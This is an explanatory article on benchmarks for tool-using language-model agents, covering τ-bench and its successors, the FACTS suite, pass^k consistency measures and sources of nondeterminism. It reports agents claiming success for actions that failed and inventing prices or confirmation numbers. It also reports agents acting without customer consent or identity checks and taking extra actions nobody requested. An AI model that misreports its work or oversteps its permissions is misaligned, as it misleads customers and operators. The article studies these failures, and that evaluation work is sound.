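# Reliability and factual accuracy benchmarks for tool-using language model agents, and what they leave untested

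## What do reliability and factual accuracy mean for an agent that uses tools?

A language model is a program that generates text. An *agent* is a language model that can also call tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or search the web. Researchers compare agents using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Reliability benchmarks give an agent the same task several times and record whether it succeeds each time. Factual accuracy benchmarks check whether the statements in a model's answers are true. Anyone choosing an agent for a help desk cares about both, but a good score on one is only weak evidence about the other, as the following invented example shows.

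### One refund, from request to grade

Suppose a shop runs an agent on its help page. A customer, Dana, asks for a refund on a kettle and asks how long customers have to request one. The agent must follow the shop's written rules, called a *domain policy*: refunds are available for 30 days after delivery, the money goes back to the card used to pay, and the customer must agree before the agent issues a refund.

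The model cannot access the shop's database directly. It writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a program and the values to run it with, such as `get_order("K-1107")`. Ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next: one kettle, $40, delivered 12 days ago. The agent asks Dana to confirm, and when she does, it calls `issue_refund("K-1107", 40)`. It then tells her that $40 is on its way and that the deadline is 30 days after delivery. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together.

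To turn this into a benchmark task, a tester replaces Dana with a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the customer from hidden instructions (who she is, what she wants, and that she is in a hurry). The tester also writes an *answer key* with three conditions: at the end, order K-1107 must show a $40 refund to the original card, nothing else in the database may have changed, and the agent's messages must have given the 30-day deadline. One complete attempt is a *trial*. To run another, the tester resets the database and restarts the conversation.

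A few lines of code can compare the database with the answer key. The messages are harder to check with code because there are so many acceptable ways to explain a deadline, so testers often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers. Anthropic describes a refund test that uses both. Code checks that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, while a judge model assesses whether the agent explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. A judge model can grade the same answer differently on different runs, and testers have to calibrate its grades against those of human graders.

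### Capability, consistency, truthfulness

Dana's case mixes three properties. *Capability* is being able to do the right thing at least once. *Consistency* is ending the same way on every trial. *Truthfulness* is writing only what is true.

Three hypothetical agents each attempt Dana's kettle refund ten times. Agent A issues the refund six times and always gives the deadline incorrectly as 60 days, so it is capable of the task but neither reliable nor factually accurate. Agent B is consistent, but it refuses the refund every time, citing a 7-day limit that does not exist. Agent C is factually accurate but never completes the refund because it keeps sending a malformed tool call. Each time, it tells Dana that the refund failed, gives her the correct deadline and passes her to a member of staff.

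Agent C is also consistent, since all its trials end in failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency so that repeated failure counts as much as repeated success. A shop wants something narrower, success every time, which also requires capability. But the broader definition is useful because it can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of trials. One always fails on orders paid with two cards, which make up a fifth of all orders, and never fails on anything else. The other has a one in five chance of failing on any order. A shop using the first agent can send two-card orders to a human and leave the rest to the agent, but a shop using the second can't predict which orders need a human. This is partly why Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent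 of capability, since a weaker system can be very dependable within its limits.

Truthfulness is distinct from the other two because an agent's actions and its account of them are separate outputs. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a user asked an agent to switch off an email auto-reply. The agent chose the right account and the right tool, but sent the setting as the text "False" where the program expected a logical value. The program treated any non-empty text as "true", so the auto-reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the returned setting and a timestamp as evidence, so nobody reading the conversation would have had a reason to check.

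Researchers have begun to grade an agent's actions and its statements separately. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) sorts failed customer-service trials into "false success", "honest failure" and cases too ambiguous to classify. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses a judge model to check the agent's actions against the policy and, separately, what the agent told the customer about the policy. As Agent A shows, the second check is necessary even when the refund goes through.

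A false statement can do harm even if the agent never mishandles a booking or a payment. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested applying for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). CTV News reported that Moffatt remembered a 90-day deadline for applying, and that the tribunal awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

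### Why the same request can end differently

Consistency needs testing because the same request can produce different behavior. The most familiar reason is *sampling*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, they would have only about a 5% chance of agreeing on all of a 300-token message. Most differences will be trivial, such as "Sure" instead of "Of course", but sampling occasionally changes which tool the agent calls.

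The customer's wording also changes in every trial, because the simulated user is itself a language model. In the service benchmark *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) keep the hidden instructions and the starting database fixed and rely on sampling on both sides of the conversation to make the trials differ. Sierra, the developer, presents this as an advantage in its own account, *τ-Bench*, since each rerun rephrases the same underlying request, much as different customers would. That seems fair, but it mixes repeating an identical request with rewording it ("cancel my subscription", "end my plan"), which Rabanser and colleagues keep apart. When a second trial fails, the cause may be the agent's own sampling or something the simulated customer wrote.

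The least obvious source of variation is arithmetic in the servers. Identical requests often get different answers even when engineers set *temperature*, which controls how randomly the program picks each token, to 0 so that it always takes the most probable one. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. The result is 0 if the machine does the addition first, because the 0.1 is lost beside so large a number, and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A model's token probabilities come from huge numbers of such sums. A server also processes many people's requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The last digits of one user's probabilities therefore depend on how many other people are using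 the server.

For most tokens this makes no difference, but it matters when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another. After that token, the outputs diverge. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

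The two accounts differ on why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel work inside the chip. Thinking Machines quotes their explanation and rejects it, because the calculations involved give exactly the same result every time if the batch is the same. It attributes the variation to the load on the server, which changes the batch size. With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, which supports the second explanation. These routines slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42, even in the better of two deterministic versions. Over a year later, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still starts from the observation that a server can produce different text for the same prompt depending on whether it processes the prompt alone or in a batch.

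These rounding effects are large enough to change a test score. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics problems at temperature 0, under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points, but fell to zero when they stored and computed numbers with 32 bits instead of 16. This is close to a worst case, because the model was small, its chains of reasoning were long and the test was short. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point.

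Small differences between runs can grow more in agents, because every tool result and message becomes part of what the model reads at the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models through 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each of 12 set-ups. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up pursuing different solutions. Scores varied between runs at least as much at temperature 0, which switches sampling off, as at the usual settings. For one model, temperature 0 also cut the share of solved tasks from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the two harnesses.

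*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation in agents with an office worker's tools. The study ran each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, ten times on each of six models, with tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical). The values they put into those calls were less consistent, at 0.69, and fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word. Agreement on the values was lower for deliberately ambiguous tasks (0.52) than for the others (0.72). The models are now old and only four tasks were ambiguous, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

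Yagubyan also found that differences between runs in the choice of tools were associated with failure, while differences in the values passed to those tools were not, and concluded that differences in values are benign. That may be true on average, since many were alternative phrasings of a search query or spellings of a date. But the auto-reply in *OfficePrism* stayed on because a call to the right tool contained one value of the wrong type.

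Some of the variation in an agent's score comes from the model that grades it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a judge model grade the same recorded trials three times, and the success rates of the two agents tested varied with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Complete reruns, with a fresh agent and a fresh simulated user, gave similar standard deviations. The ranking of the models did not change, so this is mainly a warning against reading much into a one-point gap.

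### Where a true answer can come from

What counts as a correct answer to Dana's question about the deadline depends on where the agent is supposed to find it. The agent might answer from *parametric knowledge*, which is what the model can state from training alone. A model trained on thousands of returns policies can produce a plausible deadline for any shop, but it could be wrong because this shop's rule may be unusual or newer than the training data.

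The agent might instead answer from a supplied document, such as the shop's policy. Its answer is *grounded* if the document supports every claim in it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fails the whole answer for one unsupported claim, and it doesn't allow the model to bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. A grounded answer can therefore be false. If the shop extended its deadline from 30 to 45 days last week and nobody updated the policy file, an answer of "30 days" would be grounded but wrong, and the test would reject the correct answer because the file doesn't support it.

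Web search is another source, and the agent has to choose what to search for, pick trustworthy pages and often combine information from several. A sample question in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. When a question includes an image, the model has to interpret the image correctly and supply facts that the image doesn't contain. Another sample question shows a small brown butterfly and asks for its genus.

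In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sort these sources by what the answer must agree with. An answer about a supplied document or image must agree with that material, while an answer from memory or the web must agree with the facts about the world. They note that a model that summarizes documents well may be poor at recalling facts, and vice versa. Their scheme has no separate category for the records returned by an agent's own tool calls, but a service agent relies heavily on these records, which are the only source for facts such as the delivery date of Dana's kettle.

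Whatever the source, an agent can easily avoid false statements by writing very little. "Refund deadlines vary" is true but doesn't help Dana. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count an answer as inaccurate if it avoids the user's request, even if the document supports it.

### Two lines of testing

The tests of service agents come from industry. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released *τ-Bench* on June 17, 2024, with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Sierra complained that existing benchmarks gave the agent all the information in a single exchange and reported only average performance, whereas a deployed agent has to get information from the customer, follow company rules, and do so reliably over millions of conversations. *τ-Bench* therefore emphasizes repeated trials of the same task.

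Google DeepMind announced *FACTS Grounding*, a factual accuracy benchmark that tests grounding, on December 17, 2024, and the paper by Jacovi and colleagues followed in January 2025. Many earlier grounding tests covered a single task such as summarization, while FACTS Grounding also covers other requests about a document. On December 9, 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform that hosts data-science competitions, launched the larger FACTS suite, which adds tests of memory, web search and images to a revised grounding test and averages the four results into one score. The model calls a tool only in the search test, and none of the four tests involves changing a database.

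## How does a simulated customer-service test decide whether the agent succeeded?

The original τ-bench grades an agent mostly by what it leaves in the database. When a conversation ends, a program compares the shop's or airline's records with those a correct agent would have left, then searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires. No person or judge model reads the conversation. This makes grading fast and repeatable, but an agent can pass while breaking rules that matter to the customer.

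### Mei Davis's water bottle

In an example from Yao and colleagues, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her hidden instructions tell her to mention both requests together. If the shop allows only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. She lives in zip code 80217 and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

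The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's domain policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Under the policy, it must first identify the customer by email or by name and zip code. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Under the rule that decides Mei's case, customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she can't do both. The agent is responsible for asking for consent, but the tools enforce some other rules. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order has not arrived or the new item is out of stock.

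A successful agent finds Mei's account and order, sees that the bottle costs $54.04, and calculates that exchanging the furniture would save $41.64. It gives her both figures and explains that she has to choose between returning the bottle and exchanging the furniture. Once she confirms the return, it calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. The simulated user, which can read the agent's messages but not its tool calls, then writes a marker that ends the conversation.

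The answer key for this task contains one database change, the return of the bottle, and two pieces of required text, "54.04" and "41.64". The grade, or reward, is a product:

`r = r_action × r_output`

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if both numbers appear in the agent's messages, and 0 otherwise. If either factor is 0, the grade is 0, so an agent would fail if it returned the bottle but mentioned only the $54.04, or if it gave both figures and then exchanged the furniture. The number of records the agent looks up and the way it words its messages don't affect the grade.

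The text check is crude because it searches only for strings of characters, whatever the agent said about them. An agent that swapped the two figures and told Mei that the exchange would save $54.04 would still pass this half of the test, though Mei might then choose the exchange and cause the agent to fail the other half.

### Why there is only one correct ending

Comparing databases works only if each task has one right answer. If Mei's instructions didn't say which option she preferred, she might choose the return in one trial and the exchange in the next, and an agent that served her well both times would fail once. Yao and colleagues therefore specified each customer's identity, wishes and preferences until the policy allowed only one outcome. They drafted the instructions, ran an agent based on gpt-4-turbo, read the conversation, removed any ambiguity and repeated the process. They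 also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

This work is slow, and the benchmark has only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The test also can't include some ordinary customers, such as someone who would be equally happy with a refund or a replacement, because the answer key accepts only one outcome.

In some tasks, the agent should change nothing. For example, it should refuse when an airline customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket. If such a task also requires no specific text in the agent's replies, an agent can pass without doing anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that immediately ends every conversation passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on every trial. The best model in the original paper, gpt-4o, passed 35.2% of the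 airline tasks.

### Passing without following the rules

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for good service. They give the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit consent. The policy forbids this, but the final database is the same whether or not the customer agreed.

An agent can break the policy and still get full marks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an audit of 1,368 retail trials on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In two trials with full marks, the agent changed an address without first getting the customer's confirmation. In three others, it changed the items in an order and then the delivery address, although the policy says that changing the items locks the order. The address tool accepted the change, and the database ended up the same as if the agent had made the changes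 in the permitted order. Five trials out of 1,368 is not many, but the audit checked only a few rules.

Wider checks find many more violations. Sharma, Barke and Zorn built AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a judge model to check recorded trials against them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 τ²-bench trials in which it earned full marks. In one of these, a customer with seven flight reservations wanted to cancel the ones she had made by mistake, and the agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex marked it down for writing to her and calling a tool in the same message, which the airline's policy forbids, and for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which counts as a subjective comment. It also marked the agent down for not looking up the bookings again afterwards,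 a step that came from AgentPex's own predicted plan.

Sophia probably would not have minded any of this. Writing and calling a tool in the same message accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in the Claude trials, so the 83% figure is a poor measure of how often customers were harmed. More worryingly, the same study found seven instances in which o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity.

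*Beyond Task Completion* focuses on violations that customers are more likely to care about. It counts a pass as clean only if the agent also meets six conditions: it must follow the policy, accurately describe the policy, the data and its own actions, respect the customer's wishes, and answer their questions. Across three models on τ-bench, between 27% and 78% of passes failed at least one condition. A manual review of all 131 suspect passes in the airline domain confirmed violations in about 95% of them.

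| Model | Retail trials passed | Retail trials passed cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral-Large-3 had ranked ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking, but it often invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, and it drops to last place when only clean passes count. This method treats a small misstatement as seriously as an invented price, so the exact percentages depend on how strict the conditions are. But because the ranking changes, subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score would not correct for the problem.

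Another approach is to write more of the rules into the answer key. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) presents 555 business tasks, each with its own list of checks. These can cover the final records, the order of the agent's actions, what it tells the user, and which records it must leave alone. The agent has to pass every check. Sixteen systems scored between 64% and 84%. This kind of grader could catch the missing consent in Mei's case, but only if the task's author had included a check for it.

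### How agents failed in 2024

The original τ-bench scores are out of date. The best model at the time, gpt-4o, passed 61.2% of the retail tasks, while Sierra's *τ-knowledge* noted in May 2026 that leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the tasks in the older domains. The early failures still show what the tasks require.

Yao and colleagues ran gpt-4o once on each of the 115 retail tasks and read the 40 trials that failed. Mistakes in the simulated user's instructions caused four of them. In about 55% of the other 36, the agent put a wrong value into a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted to swap a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to identify the only lamp in the inventory that matched the request.

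In another 25%, the agent misunderstood the rules and made the wrong type of call. For instance, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the agent exchanged one straight away. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the second item could no longer be exchanged. In the remaining 19%, the agent finished only part of the job. One customer asked it to correct the address on all of their orders, and it stopped after checking one.

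To see how much the agents relied on the written policy, the researchers removed it. On the retail tasks, gpt-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of the shop's rules are close to common sense, so an agent can do well without reading them, and a good retail score is weak evidence that it follows instructions. On the airline tasks, gpt-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent can't guess the airline's baggage rules, under which the number of free bags depends on both cabin and membership level. The weaker gpt-3.5-turbo lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, probably because it had hardly applied the rules even when it had them.

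The 10.8% is also far below the 38% that an agent can score by doing nothing. A likely reason is that an agent without the policy grants requests it should refuse. All the airline figures are rough because a Princeton leaderboard's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks.

### When the customer has tools too

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. But a customer whose phone has stopped working also has to do things the agent can't do remotely, such as checking the status bar or restarting the phone. τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer does these things. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the customer has 30 for a mock phone. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer calls `toggle_airplane_mode()` and reports what happened.

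Sierra's researchers wrote the τ-bench tasks by hand, but for telecom they used software to build tasks by combining small faults. Each fault has three pieces of code. For airplane mode, the first switches it on before the conversation starts, the second is the tool call that switches it off, and the third is an *assertion*, a check on the final state, such as whether the phone has service. The software picks at most one fault from each of 15 groups, then confirms that the fixes solve the whole problem and that the problem remains until every fix is in place. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose 114, each with two to nine faults.

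A telecom grade depends only on whether the assertions hold at the end, so the agent can take any route to a working phone, and the rest of the database doesn't have to match an answer key. This is fairer to an agent that finds an unexpected solution, but it is also more lenient, because an agent that had the customer change unrelated settings along the way would still pass.

Barres and colleagues removed the customer to test how much of the difficulty came from dealing with one. They gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including those for the phone. gpt-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when it had to guide a customer, 18 percentage points fewer than when it acted alone. The drop for o4-mini was 25 points. Some of this gap may be because the summary also stated the criteria for success, which an agent talking to a customer had to work out for itself.

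Scores also fell as tasks required more actions, even when the agent worked alone. The gap between working alone and working with a customer narrowed from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. With a customer, agents solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. When the researchers gave the agent the full list of correct tool calls, so that it only had to carry them out with the customer, both models improved, o4-mini more than gpt-4.1.

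Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was described as a patient 41-year-old office administrator than as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. When the customer had no described personality, agents did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse.

### When the rules are spread over 698 documents

Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, on March 18, 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, it adds a banking domain and spoken conversations, and corrects tasks in the three older domains. Harbor's *tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks in the text part.

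What counts as a pass varies across the four domains, and descriptions of the grading differ. Some tasks now include goals written in ordinary language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", which a judge model can check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes such goals in retail but not in airline, while Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government library of AI tests, describes them in airline but not in retail. These differences hardly affect the scores of the one model that Inspect Evals compares. GPT-5 scored 82.5% in retail, 58.0% in airline and 93.9% in telecom, against 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8% on the official leaderboard, with all three gaps within one standard error.

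*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking domain in which the agent has to search for the rules in 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. In the older domains, the agent starts with the whole policy and a complete list of its own tools. In banking, it starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so it can't use one of those unless it finds the right page. Each of the 97 tasks requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

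In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. In another, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to notice that the two policies interact and handle the limit request before filing the dispute. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

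The grade again comes mainly from the final database, but the tasks are designed so that more procedural mistakes show up there. The records differ if the agent handles the dispute and the credit limit in the wrong order, or if it takes actions the customer didn't request. Sierra found that many models performed all the expected actions and then took extra ones without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card.

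An agent that does nothing also scores poorly on this test. Agents without access to the documents passed only about 2% of the tasks, and Shi and colleagues attribute those passes to two tasks that test whether the agent avoids making up missing information.

Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. In March 2026, the best agent passed 25.5% of the tasks when it had to search for documents. When agents were given exactly the documents each task needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%. Agents missed connections between products. For example, when asked to find the highest savings rate, many chose an account with a promotional bonus for credit-card holders, although another account paid more without the bonus. Agents did worse with all 698 documents in the prompt than when they had to search, and no model passed more than about 12% of the tasks.

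Scores have since risen, though banking remains much harder than the older domains. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score, 51.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test.

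## How is consistency across repeated trials calculated, and what has it shown?

The main score on τ-bench is the *mean success rate*, the share of trials that succeed, averaged over tasks. Because an average can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. When k is 1, pass^k equals the mean success rate, and as k rises, pass^k can only stay level or fall.

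The similar-looking pass@k is an older measure from tests of code-writing models. It is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, so it can only stay level or rise as k increases. It suits programming because a programmer can generate twenty versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can't choose among attempts in this way.

### Four tasks, eight trials each

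Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. To estimate pass^k, the tester considers every possible group of k trials and works out what share of the groups contain only successes:

`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If there are fewer than k successes, the result is 0. For pass@k, the tester subtracts the share of groups that contain only failures:

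`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

The tester then averages over all the tasks. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole test many times.

Take two invented agents, A and B (not the ones that handled Dana's kettle), each with four tasks and eight trials per task.

| | Successes on each task | Mean success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
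| Agent A | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 75% | 21% | 100% |

For each of B's tasks, 15 of the 70 ways to choose four trials from eight include neither failure, so B's pass^4 is 21%. Because each task has only two failures, any four trials must include a success, so B's pass@4 is 100%. A's pass^8 is still 75%, while B's is 0.

### How high or low pass^k can be

Averaged over tasks, pass^k can never exceed the mean success rate. If an agent has a chance p of passing one trial of a task, its chance of passing all k independent trials is p^k, which is never more than p. When k is greater than 1, pass^k equals the mean only if p is 0 or 1 on every task, as it seems to be for agent A.

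The lower limit is the mean raised to the power k, which an agent reaches only if p is the same on every task. Suppose p is 50% on one task and 100% on another. The mean is 75%, and its square is 56%, but pass^2 is the average of 25% and 100%, or 62.5%. Any difference in p between tasks raises pass^k above this limit, because the easier tasks raise the average of p^k by more than the harder ones lower it (Jensen's inequality).

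`mean^k ≤ pass^k ≤ mean`

Agent B's pass^4 of 21% can be below the lower limit of 0.75⁴, or 32%, because the limits apply to an agent's true chances of success, and 21% is an estimate from eight trials. An agent with a true 75% chance on every task would usually produce uneven results, such as 8, 6, 5 and 5 successes, which give an estimate of 34%. Over many repetitions of the test, its estimates would average 32%.

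An agent with a score near the upper limit keeps failing the same tasks, while one with a score near the lower limit could fail almost any task. Dividing pass^k by the mean gives the chance that an agent that has just passed a task would also pass the next k − 1 trials of it, which is a more intuitive number.

### τ-bench scores since 2024

In the original retail test, gpt-4o had a mean success rate of 61.2% but a pass^8 of less than 25%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. After one success on a task, its chance of passing that task seven more times in a row was about 40% at best. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so differences in the customer's wording probably caused much of this variation.

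Average scores have risen a lot since then, but public leaderboards often report only the average. OpenRouter, a company that routes developers' requests to models hosted by many providers, regularly reruns the airline tasks from τ²-bench. In its *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 80.0%, on November 20, 2026. That is far above gpt-4o's 35.2% in 2024, though corrections to faulty tasks may account for part of the rise.

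OpenRouter doesn't report pass^k for any k above 1. For many models it gives the standard deviation of the score between runs, such as 1.4 percentage points for second-placed Qwen3.5 397B. This measures how much the total score varies, but the total can stay the same while the agent passes different tasks each time. In one of OpenRouter's sample tasks, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket booked more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. The policy forbids this, and gpt-4o-mini refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

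Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard*, last updated in April 2026, collects scores from developers and from Sierra. Its introduction explains pass^k, but it lists only one score per model. It lists GLM-4.7 at 87.4%, as reported by the model's developer, Z.ai, and the newer GLM-5 at 63.2%, taken from the official leaderboard. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. Steel.dev warns that the prompts, tools and number of trials differ between submissions.

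Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement mentions that some models with lower scores on the banking tasks are much more consistent across trials, but it doesn't name them. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports outcome consistency across repeated runs, which credits repeated failure as well as repeated success. On that measure, an agent that passed 32.1% of trials scored higher (0.69) than one that passed 80.8% (0.65).

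CAR-bench, a related agent benchmark, reports both the mean and pass^3. On its *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 has a higher mean than Claude Opus 4.6 (68% versus 67%) but a lower pass^3 (53% versus 58%). Although the one-point difference in means could easily be chance, a buyer who saw only the means would pick GPT-5.2, which repeats its successes less often.

### Twenty trials of 507 business tasks

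Thinkingbox-bench, which Microsoft researchers released in August 2026, has far more data on repeated trials. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 trials per model. The tasks involve five fictional companies: an electronics retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. In the last two, the agent works on an internal support desk for employees. The researchers based the tasks on confidential records of real support work, keeping the structure of the problems but inventing all the names and data.

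Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The guest, played by a simulated user, leaves the booking reference out of the first message and supplies it only if the agent asks. To pass, the agent must add the request ("away from elevators and ice machines") to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. It must also tell the guest that the room is subject to availability, and a judge model checks that it does.

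Only 30 of the 507 tasks have a check like this on the final message. The other 477 are graded only on the records, much as in τ-bench, so an agent can pass them while telling the customer something false. The agent can take any route to the right result, but it fails if it creates duplicate tickets or changes unrelated records.

The Thinkingbox software starts new copies of the company's systems before each trial, because the formulas for pass^k and pass@k assume that trials are independent.

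The table shows results for six of the models. When k equals the number of trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time.

| Model | Mean success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 trials (pass^20) | Tasks passed in some trials | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
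| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the hypothetical agents A and B. Their mean scores differ by one point, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 trials. After passing a task once, Astra had about a 78% chance of passing it in all of the next 19 trials, compared with about 23% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 passed 93.9% of tasks at least once in 20 trials (pass@20), the highest of all 18 models, while Astra passed 71.0%.

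Astra looks like the better choice for a company's help desk because its results were unpredictable on only a quarter of the tasks, compared with four fifths for Kimi-K3. But that consistency is useful only if the company can tell in advance which requests are among the 147 that Astra never handled correctly.

Most of the pass^20 figures in the table are lower than those Li and colleagues report, because they use a simpler formula, (c/n)^k. Their figure for Kimi-K3, for example, is 17.60%. The formula treats trials as drawn with replacement, so the same trial can be counted more than once. A task with 19 successes in 20 trials therefore counts as 36% in the average, even though a set of all 20 trials must include the failure. Li and colleagues chose this formula because the unbiased estimate is 0 for every task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weaker models apart.

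However, the simpler formula overestimates consistency. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing a task, its true pass^20 on that task is 36%, but the formula gives 52% on average when applied to 20 trials. It has also led to two published pass^20 figures for GPT-5.4. Microsoft reports 25.25% and the paper reports 30.62%, though both count 128 tasks that the model passed every time.

The paper's figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is exactly 241 out of 507, so it seems to follow the unbiased formula while the others don't. The printed numbers therefore understate Opus 5's lead. Reporting the unbiased estimate at a lower k, such as 5 or 10, would have avoided most of this problem, because a model could then get credit for a task without succeeding on every trial.

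### Failed runs that end cleanly

Li and colleagues also examined 79,853 failed trials by 12 models to see how many failures someone who didn't check the database would miss. In 85% of the trials, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message that didn't ask a question. In 81%, it also made at least one tool call that changes records. In 67%, it did both, and the last tool result contained no explicit error.

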